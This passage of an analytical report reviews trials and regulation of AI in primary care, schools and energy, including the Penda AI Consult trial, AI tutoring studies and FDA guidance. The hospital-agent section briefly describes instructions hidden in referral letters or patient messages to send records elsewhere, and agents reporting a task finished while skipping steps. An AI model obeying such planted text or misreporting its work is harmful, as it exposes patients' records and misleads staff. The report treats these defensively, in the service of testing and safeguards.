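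The trial measured patients' outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them after three and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed a higher level of care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in made the final judgement.

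Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group. Neither result is strong evidence of an effect, since the adjusted estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

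The tool improved physicians' ratings of the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure, but some of these comparisons involved very few patients. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the average saving on antibiotics.

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. As in the American study, people with access to good advice often didn't use it.

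#### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so preventing an error usually doesn't prevent a treatment failure. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in one visit out of 14, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure. It would then prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 visits, reducing the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.6%. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so over 1,000 patients a year would avoid a treatment failure.

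The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub> is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0353 / 0.000016, or about 17,300 patients per group.

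Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds a little less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | After allowing for shared clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |

The researchers planned their trial to detect the larger fall, a halving of treatment failure. That takes about 7,700 patients, allowing for 10% dropping out, and they aimed for 9,000. Detecting the smaller fall would take nearly 58,000. Enrolling that many at the trial's actual pace would have taken about 17 months, and by then Penda might well have wanted to replace GPT-4o with a newer model.

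The trial makes it unlikely that AI Consult halves treatment failure, but a reduction of a fifth is still quite possible. Deaths and hospital admissions are even rarer than treatment failure, so detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

The evidence on safety has the same problem. The researchers linked no serious harm to AI Consult, and they call it safe in their summary. But by the 3/n rule, no harm among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,600, even before allowing for patients sharing clinicians. At Penda, that rate could mean a serious injury every day or two. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial couldn't rule out rare harms.

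A clinic network deciding whether to use such a tool can reasonably conclude that it improves the quality of recorded decisions, costs little and is unlikely to cause frequent serious harm. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Networks could learn more by pooling their data, or by studying patients at higher risk, for whom a prevented error is more likely to matter. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the results might differ elsewhere. A network with weaker supervision might have more to gain from the tool but might also be worse at noticing its mistakes.

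### What the FDA regulates

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the United States, whether such software is regulated as a medical device would depend on what it does and who uses it. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions and on wellness products. The guidance describes how the agency intends to apply the law, but it isn't law itself.

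Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

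Under the FDA's previous guidance, software that offered one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally didn't qualify. Under the revised guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a language model. AI Consult gives a reason with each warning, which a clinician can compare with the patient's record and the local guideline. But a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer. A company would have a stronger case if its software showed the exact guideline passage and the facts it relied on.

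| Software | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| A tool like AI Consult | Probably not a device, if clinicians can check its reasons |
| AI that reads mammograms | A device, because it analyses images |
| A chatbot that gives tips on sleep and exercise | Probably covered by the lenient policy on low-risk wellness products |
| A chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital | Outside the exclusion for clinicians' software; its status depends on its intended purpose |
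| An AI that orders drugs by itself | Probably outside the exclusion, because it does more than recommend |

### Are health chatbots medical devices?

US law defines a medical device partly by its intended purpose, so OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment matters. But regulators can also consider a company's other statements and conduct. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the product can help "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Deciding how urgently someone needs care is triage, and nurses who do it by telephone are doing medical work. On this argument, a product is a medical device if the company invites people to connect their medical records and ask about symptoms, regardless of its terms of use.

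A general chatbot, on the other hand, resembles a medical encyclopedia or a search engine, which people also consult about chest pain. If every general model that can discuss symptoms counted as a device, the FDA would have to review nearly all of them. Companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse health questions, and some people would then get no advice. Refusing would cause some harm, as doing nothing did in Wu and colleagues' test.

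OpenAI built and advertised ChatGPT Health for health, so the argument for regulating it is considerably stronger than for ordinary ChatGPT. A regulator could treat the two differently, and could also regulate only the riskiest function, advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest requirements like those for medical devices, or at least outside evidence on emergencies before wide release. Such evidence wouldn't require data on every disease, which OpenAI has called infeasible. A few hundred varied emergencies, chosen by someone other than the company, would be a great improvement on four.

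Frequent updates needn't prevent this. The FDA already lets device makers get some planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. A chatbot's developer could use the emergency cases for those tests.

### When AI operates hospital software

An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by operating other software. In a hospital, it might find a test result, order a repeat, book an appointment and write to the patient. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from checking each piece of AI advice to supervising systems that produce too much for anyone to check. When those systems are agents, their output will include actions, such as ordering tests and writing to patients.

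Tests of written advice don't cover several mistakes an AI agent can make when it carries out a task. An agent can choose the right drug but order it for the wrong patient, or order a test twice because the first order was slow to appear. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

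Omissions also become harder to notice. If an agent reports that it has dealt with a patient's results but hasn't arranged the follow-up scan, the task looks finished and staff might not open the record again. The hospital's software should therefore check that the required steps took place, without relying on the agent's report.

An agent also reads text written by people outside the hospital, including referral letters and patients' messages. Someone could hide instructions in this text, such as to send a record to another address. A hospital can reduce this danger by giving the agent only the permissions it needs for one task. For example, an agent that books appointments doesn't need permission to prescribe drugs or export records.

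Ordinary mistakes with permissions are also a risk. During the Penda trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult. The researchers quickly corrected the error, which mainly threatened the quality of their data. The same mistake with an agent could let it place orders in a ward where nobody was supervising it.

A hospital can first test the agent on a copy of its record system with invented patients, counting separately how often it picks the wrong patient, duplicates an order or misses a step. The hospital can then let the agent prepare real orders for staff to approve. If it later allows some actions without approval, it should start with those that are easy to undo, such as booking an appointment, and keep a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from those of staff.

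### Privacy of health records

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover apps that patients send their own records to. The same test result can therefore be protected differently in two OpenAI products. If a hospital enters it into ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI handles it on the hospital's behalf and HIPAA applies. If the patient uploads it to ChatGPT Health, the main protections are OpenAI's promises, consumer protection law and state privacy laws. Patients may not realise that different rules apply once they connect their records.

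OpenAI's promise not to train its foundation models on these conversations deals with only one risk. Someone could still steal the records, a court could order the company to hand them over, or a relative could open the app. Before connecting a record, a patient should be able to find out how long the company keeps it, who can read it, and whether deleting it also deletes the conversations about it.

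The studies took some useful precautions. Agweyu and colleagues removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before the model processed a record, and told patients that an AI might assist the clinician. Removing names isn't always enough, because an unusual disease, an exact age and a date can identify someone. Wu and colleagues therefore also changed details such as ages, laboratory values and medical histories before using cases in their benchmark.

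Their work also shows why training a model on patients' records needs care. To test whether companies could cheat on the benchmark, they trained a small medical model on its public cases. The model became almost perfect on those cases but not on the private ones, so it had largely memorised the answers. A hospital that trains a model on patients' records should test whether the model can reveal them and control access to the model as strictly as access to the records.

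Privacy can conflict with safety. A chatbot can give better advice about a fall if told that the patient takes blood thinners, and a developer that follows up with users can find out whether the chatbot's advice harmed them. Both require personal data. Developers can reduce the conflict by asking only for the facts needed to answer a question, and by seeking separate consent for follow-up so that patients can get advice without becoming research subjects.

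## Education: learning, dependence and the protection of children

A pupil who copies an AI's answers can hand in excellent homework and learn nothing from it. The teacher may not notice until an exam months later, or until a new topic depends on the one the pupil skipped. A clinic can phone its patients after two weeks to ask whether they are better, but a school's usual evidence of progress is marked homework, which can improve while the pupil falls behind.

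Anyone testing an AI for schools has to measure how well students perform with the tool separately from what they can do without it, because a 13-year-old practises algebra to learn to do it alone. For a clerk writing to patients about unpaid invoices, performance with the tool may be all that matters.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both in an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained some mathematics, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Some pupils practised with textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) but gave hints instead of answers.

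| Practice with | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks out of 100 in the exam, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that most pupils with GPT Base just asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. These pupils wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. A satisfaction survey, the cheapest way to evaluate a tutor, would therefore have missed the harm to the GPT Base group and shown a benefit to the GPT Tutor group that did not exist.

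Pupils copying wrong answers was one cause of the harm, and this would happen less with today's models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. The other cause was that pupils skipped the practice, and a tool that is nearly always right gives them even less reason to do it. The experiment can't show exactly why GPT Tutor was safer, because the researchers both gave it the correct solutions and told it to withhold them. The exam came straight after the practice, so the 17% measures learning lost in a few lessons at one school and doesn't show that pupils lose skills they already have.

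Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that relying on chatbots can reduce learning. In their review of this research, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describe a study of a mathematics platform used by American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text-based practice problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Nobody watched the students use ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why only the easily copied problems would be affected.

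### How much good evidence exists

In their November 2026 review, Walker and colleagues found 52 studies with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Most of the 52 are randomised trials. Forty-two cover tools for students and 12 cover tools for teachers, including two that cover both. The number had more than doubled since the March edition, but most of the new studies came from universities, and only five of those on students took place in American schools. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, directs a Stanford centre that works with OpenAI on measuring learning, so the review isn't entirely independent of the industry, although its findings aren't favourable to it.

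Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide practice than when it produced work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. In one trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who learned an unfamiliar topic with AI still knew more about it a week later. Students who used the AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it. None of the studies shows whether gains last for more than a short time.

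*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on whether AI improves learning. All 39 were favourable, but the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Pooling results can't correct for studies that tested students while they still had the AI, so a school that is told a meta-analysis has proved AI improves learning would do better to ask the supplier for one good trial with pupils like its own.

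### What a standard deviation of learning means

Most of the trials report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils are within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers use this unit because a gain of five marks can mean different things on different tests.

A gain is easier to picture as the progress of a pupil who starts exactly in the middle, at the 50th percentile. If everyone else stays where they were, the pupil's new percentile is:

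100 × Φ(d)

Here d is the gain in standard deviations, and Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve below d. A gain of 0.06 moves the pupil to the 52nd percentile, 0.14 to the 56th and 0.26 to the 60th. Good human tutoring programmes average about 0.3, which moves the pupil to the 62nd.

Effects measured in standard deviations are hard to compare across studies. When pupils have similar scores, the standard deviation is small, so a few extra correct answers look like a large gain. A test written to match the lessons also tends to show larger gains than a general one. An effect of 0.26 in one country and 0.06 in another therefore doesn't prove that the first product is four times as good.

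### Tutoring that starts with a mistake

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of LearnLM on Eedi with 165 British pupils. The trial tested help that pupils received after a wrong answer, without asking for it. The results depend heavily on when the researchers measured learning.

| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor checking |
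|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring beat the hint by about 26 percentage points on the repeated question, but by less than five on the next topic, which is closer to a test of what pupils could do alone. A company that published only the repeated-question result would make any kind of tutoring look much more effective than it is.

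LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The safest conclusion is that supervised AI tutoring was about as good as human tutoring and better than a hint. Pupils believed they were chatting with a person, which may have made them try harder than they would for a machine.

Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, ending in a standard mathematics test that Eedi didn't write. The trial compares ordinary practice, a human tutor, an AI tutor, and an AI tutor that has information about the individual pupil. Eedi planned to publish the results in summer 2026, probably too late for the Stanford review, which covers papers up to June. A human checks every AI message in this trial too, so it won't test unsupervised tutoring.

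AI can also advise the tutor instead of drafting the whole conversation. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggested three replies for human tutors to choose from. Among 1,000 primary school pupils, those whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached nine points for pupils of the weakest tutors.

### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

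Of these trials, the one in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) found the largest gain for schoolchildren. It involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes in each school and year group used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. This mode asks questions instead of giving solutions. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned.

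Pupils in those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, which Google describes as a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, so about 7% missed it. The rates were similar in both groups.

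Google also equates the gain of 0.258 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The comparison sounds impressive partly because pupils in those countries usually learn so little in a year.

The trial tested a whole way of teaching, including the devices, the pair work and the discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so training can't explain the result, but the comparison classes weren't given similar lessons without AI. Google acknowledges that the teachers' contribution was essential.

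Stronger pupils benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average. On this pattern, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. A ministry that bought the programme to help struggling pupils could see its average rise while the gap between pupils widened.

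### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, which offers free lessons and exercises online, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose which year groups would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily catch-up sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without a conversational AI.

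The Khanmigo year groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. Some pupils left the sessions as their scores improved, which lowered the average gain. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part for a full year is 0.14 standard deviations. This is a useful gain for about $15 per pupil, compared with the several thousand dollars that intensive human tutoring often costs.

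But the extra practice alone could explain the result, because other research found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo. The comparison is imperfect, since no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy without the AI. If the comparison is roughly right, almost none of the gain depended on the AI, even though the programme as a whole is worth having.

The message records show why. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were off-topic or attempts to get the answer, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often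 pupils used Khanmigo.

### OpenAI's study mode and the Estonian trial

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised study of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. The students prepared for two exams using either study mode or Google Search and YouTube without AI summaries. Those with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into their study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were adults preparing for an imminent exam, so the study provides little evidence about children or lasting knowledge.

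In Estonia, OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study that follows nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 for several months. It had no results to report when it announced the study in March 2026. A study of this length could show whether reliance on AI weakens persistence or independent thought. However, much of the measuring system consists of AI graders that score students' conversations with ChatGPT, and it includes exam scores only where partners supply them. A student could score well on those conversations and still struggle to work without AI. The most useful result would be from a supervised exam without AI, comparing students who had access to it during the study with similar students who didn't.

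### Why guided and free use have different effects

When pupils use AI freely, they decide how much of the thinking to hand over, and handing over all of it is usually quickest. In Turkey, most pupils with GPT Base asked for answers. In Sierra Leone, pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. The pupils in Sierra Leone were working on a task set by their teacher, with a partner beside them and a class discussion to follow.

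Guardrails on an AI tutor don't by themselves make pupils put in effort. Khanmigo withheld answers, and most pupils hardly used it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports a starker case from two trials of an AI reading tutor for primary school pupils. Among those working on their own in dedicated sessions, nearly half never opened it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Human tutors who encouraged them raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

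Giving pupils a reason to pay attention to the AI's advice seems to help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in Tennessee, in which AI help added most when pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Under that rule, a pupil who ignores an explanation will probably have to do more exercises. Even so, the gains on a later test were marginal.

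### What the English standards ask of a tutor

An AI tutor that only explains algebra may fall outside the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but in England the Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets detailed product safety standards for companies that sell AI to schools. A company that builds its tutor on another firm's model is responsible for assuring that the whole product meets the standards. In January 2026, the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks, writing in Schools Week, quotes the education secretary as wanting "to get ahead of emerging harms".

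The standards mostly describe how a product should behave and leave the testing to others. The tests below are for a mathematics tutor like Eedi's that works with pupils of about 13 but sends its messages without a human approving each one.

#### Cognitive development

By default, the tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect when pupils are letting it think for them, for instance by pasting in text instead of writing an answer, and report this to the teacher. The developer should publish a plan for the product's effect on child development, including what it will measure and when it will review the results.

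Testers can pose as pupils who want the answer without doing the work. They might type a random number as their "attempt", claim to be the teacher, or ask the same thing in ten ways. If the tutor never gives the solution early in 300 varied conversations, it probably does so in fewer than 1% of similar conversations.

Passing this test wouldn't show that the rule helps anyone learn, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Walker and colleagues include a study of 199 American college students in which those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Another study found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use the AI. Adults may be better than 13-year-olds at learning from a finished solution, so the English rule is still a reasonable default for children. The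 department says it may change the standards as evidence comes in.

The decisive trial would compare pupils who have the tutor with pupils who do the same exercises without it, and test both groups without AI some weeks later. It would have to be much larger than the Sierra Leone trial, which, judging by its margin of error, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, a similar trial would need about ten times as many classes, or roughly 500.

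#### Emotional and social development

The department doesn't want pupils to mistake the tutor for a friend. Outside short role-plays, the tutor should avoid phrases such as "I think", and it shouldn't have a name or character that suggests a person. It shouldn't invite pupils to talk about their feelings or say things like "You can trust me". Sessions should have a time limit that only a teacher can lift. If a pupil seems to be growing dependent on the tutor, it should alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

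To test whether a tutor starts acting as a companion, adults can play a lonely pupil who thanks the tutor, asks whether it likes them, tells it a secret and comes back the next day. The conversations should continue over several weeks, because a tutor might behave well for ten messages but act like a companion after 200. Testers would count replies that claim feelings, encourage secrecy or keep a personal subject going. A school could also ask pupils before and after a term whom they turn to when they are stuck or upset, and compare their answers with those of pupils who don't have the tutor.

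The rule would make an AI tutor less personal. Nearly a fifth of the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts changed the tone or persona, often to make a message more personal, and one tutor regretted that LearnLM couldn't greet a pupil it had already helped. Working alone, the AI would have to leave that warmth to the classroom teacher. It could also no longer pass for a person, and some pupils might then take less notice of it.

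Companion-like AI isn't always harmful. Walker and colleagues describe a 14-day trial in which 134 university students discussed their social problems with an AI or wrote about them in a journal. The AI groups became more confident in social situations. Nobody has shown how months of such conversations affect 13-year-olds, and mathematics lessons are a poor setting for testing this.

#### Mental health

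The tutor should recognise signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", and sudden increases in use at night. It should respond supportively, always direct the pupil to human help, and alert the safeguarding lead when necessary. The developer should publish its crisis protocol.

Testers can check how an AI tutor responds to distress by placing messages about it within ordinary mathematics work, using slang, spelling mistakes and several languages. The mathematics matters because irrelevant detail can disable a safeguard, as it did with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. If the tutor responds correctly to all 60 messages in a varied set, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar messages.

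The school should also test whether false alarms slow the response to real ones. Suppose 1,000 pupils use the tutor in a week and two of them are in real distress. A detector that catches 90% of distressed pupils and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send about 22 alerts, only about two of them real. 13-year-olds often exaggerate, for example by writing that fractions make them want to die. A safeguarding lead who reads 20 such messages every week may start to skim the alerts. The school should therefore plant a few test alerts, including some at night and in the holidays, and record how long a person takes to respond.

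#### Manipulation

The tutor shouldn't flatter pupils, claim unjustified certainty, or motivate them with guilt, threats or talk of what their classmates have finished. It shouldn't prolong sessions to increase use or steer pupils towards paid features.

Testers can easily measure flattery by submitting each wrong solution twice, once without comment and once saying that they worked on it all evening and are sure it's right. If the tutor accepts more mistakes when the comment is included, it is flattering the pupil instead of correcting the mathematics. To check whether the tutor prolongs sessions, testers can say goodbye at random points and count how often it replies with another question. LearnLM might do badly on this test, since it kept questioning pupils who had already understood. The standards allow persistent questions with a clear teaching purpose, so an experienced teacher would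 have to judge which questions qualify.

The standards also create a privacy problem, because a product has to monitor how long each child works, at what hour and in what mood to report dependence and distress. The department wants companies to store as little data as possible and to show teachers the level of a pupil's emotional engagement but not the pupil's words. A school should ask to see what appears on the teacher's screen before it agrees to this monitoring.

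Davies (2026) took part in a consultation of pupils that influenced the new sections, and suspects in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools already in schools don't yet meet them. A school can check whether a tool meets several of the rules in an afternoon, by typing in a question and asking for the answer.

### School bans and the case for access

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States stopped much of their pupils' use of generative AI. New York's one-year pause covers about 600,000 children up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14), two-thirds of its pupils (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). High schools may use AI in limited ways, such as in lessons about AI. The city still allows technology that helps pupils with disabilities or those learning English, but has banned companion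 chatbots. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city will spend the year "studying the impacts of this technology" (ABC News, *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school*, 2026).

Los Angeles went further on age by including high schools. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the district now blocks all generative AI tools on pupils' school laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and the school board. The block applies for the 2026–27 school year while officials write new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*). The district has reason to be wary, because the AI platform it launched for pupils in 2024 later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

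The main argument for access is that pupils will use AI anyway. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, points out that schools can't control phones and computers at home, and thinks they should teach pupils when to use AI and which thinking to do themselves. A school ban could end guided use, which looks more promising, and leave pupils with only unguided use, which did harm in Turkey. The argument is stronger for a 17-year-old about to start work or university than for an eight-year-old. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found experts and students in Los Angeles divided.

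The evidence for keeping general chatbots out of young pupils' practice is stronger than the evidence for banning teacher-led lessons like those in Sierra Leone. But nobody has good long-term evidence on either for children this young, and a district that waits a year before exposing hundreds of thousands of them isn't giving up a proven benefit. In Tennessee, most of the gain would probably have happened without the AI.

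New York's limits on teachers, which include a ban on using AI for grading, also have some support. Walker and colleagues describe a Turkish trial in which researchers gave secondary teachers a general AI assistant. The teachers used it mostly to produce materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI, and pupils of the weaker teachers learned less. Other trials found that AI saved teachers time on planning or helped them give more feedback, so a ban on every use by teachers would go too far.

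*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were moving away from their bans within months. This time they could use the restrictions to study how AI affects learning. When New York is ready to allow a guided AI tutor, it could choose the first classes by lottery, with parents' consent, and give those classes and the ones still waiting the same exam without AI. At 25 pupils per class, the pause covers about 24,000 classes, and the trial would need about 500 of them to detect a loss of 0.1 standard deviations in exam scores.

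## Energy: grids, nuclear plants and research

AI does four kinds of work in energy. Researchers use it to study fusion, batteries and new materials. Power companies and government agencies use it for paperwork and planning, such as preparing reactor licences or checking whether a new power station can join the grid. AI can also advise the people who run equipment, or control the equipment itself. Mistakes in research usually waste time and money, but when AI controls equipment directly, a mistake can do damage before anyone notices.

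| Kind of use | Example | Main hazard | Result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | DeepMind's fusion experiments | A lost experiment or a damaged machine | Held plasma in chosen shapes | DeepMind now works with a fusion company |
| Paperwork and planning | Document search at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant | Engineers miss an important record | Managers report savings without figures | The supplier offers an assistant to all US plants |
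| Advice to operators | GridMind | An operator follows bad advice | Correct answers in simulations | Prototype |
| Direct control | Cooling in Google's data centres | Equipment overheats or shuts down | About 30% less energy used for cooling | Google and DeepMind later tested the method in other buildings |

### Research

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled a tokamak, an experimental fusion machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot hydrogen away from its walls. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. It then adjusted 19 magnetic coils in the real machine 10,000 times a second and held the hydrogen in several shapes that physicists wanted to study.

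The network controlled equipment directly, but each experiment lasted only seconds and nobody depended on the machine for electricity. More will be at stake in larger tokamaks, where a sudden loss of control can damage the walls. In 2025, DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that was building a larger tokamak, to plan its first experiments using simulations.

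Research on materials is safer still in its early stages, because laboratory tests normally catch a bad prediction. A battery could still pass its first tests and then catch fire after a thousand charges, but a company can manage this risk with ordinary product testing, whether a person or an AI proposed the material.

Energy is a large part of the US Genesis Mission's research programme. In early 2026, the Department of Energy offered $293 million for work on 26 challenges. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reported in March that more than a third of the challenges concern nuclear energy and that the department was still setting up the teams. OpenAI's promised search for better superconductors is also still a plan. None of this is yet evidence that AI will make energy cheaper or cleaner.

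### Paperwork and planning

#### Searching a nuclear plant's records

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, has about 2 billion pages in its databases. One of its vice presidents estimates that staff spend 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, roughly the work of eight full-time employees. The plant now uses software from a start-up called Atomic Canyon. The start-up's search models were trained on 53 million pages of US regulatory records because general AI products had struggled with nuclear jargon.

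Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose supercomputer was used to train the models, quotes managers who say productivity has risen, but gives no measurements. Atomic Canyon has since launched an assistant for the whole US nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The company is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which would move the software closer to giving advice.

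Engineers may not notice when the search misses a record. Suppose 40 records matter to a decision about a valve, and the software has a 95% chance of finding each one. If misses are independent, it will find all 40 only 13% of the time. Diablo Canyon could test the software on old investigations, such as one into a problem with a single valve that took staff 181 working days. The plant could give the software the original question and count how many it finds of the records that staff eventually needed.

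#### Drafting a reactor licence

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a test of software called Gordian. Gordian used an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor to produce 208 pages of a licence application in one day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert checked the result and praised its quality, but the department didn't publish the number of errors. Nobody was applying to build this reactor, so the test doesn't show how the regulator would have responded.

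Gordian converted an existing safety analysis, which is much easier than deciding whether a reactor is safe. Conversion can still introduce dangerous mistakes. For example, if it drops the temperature limit from the statement that a pump is adequate below 60°C, a reader may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

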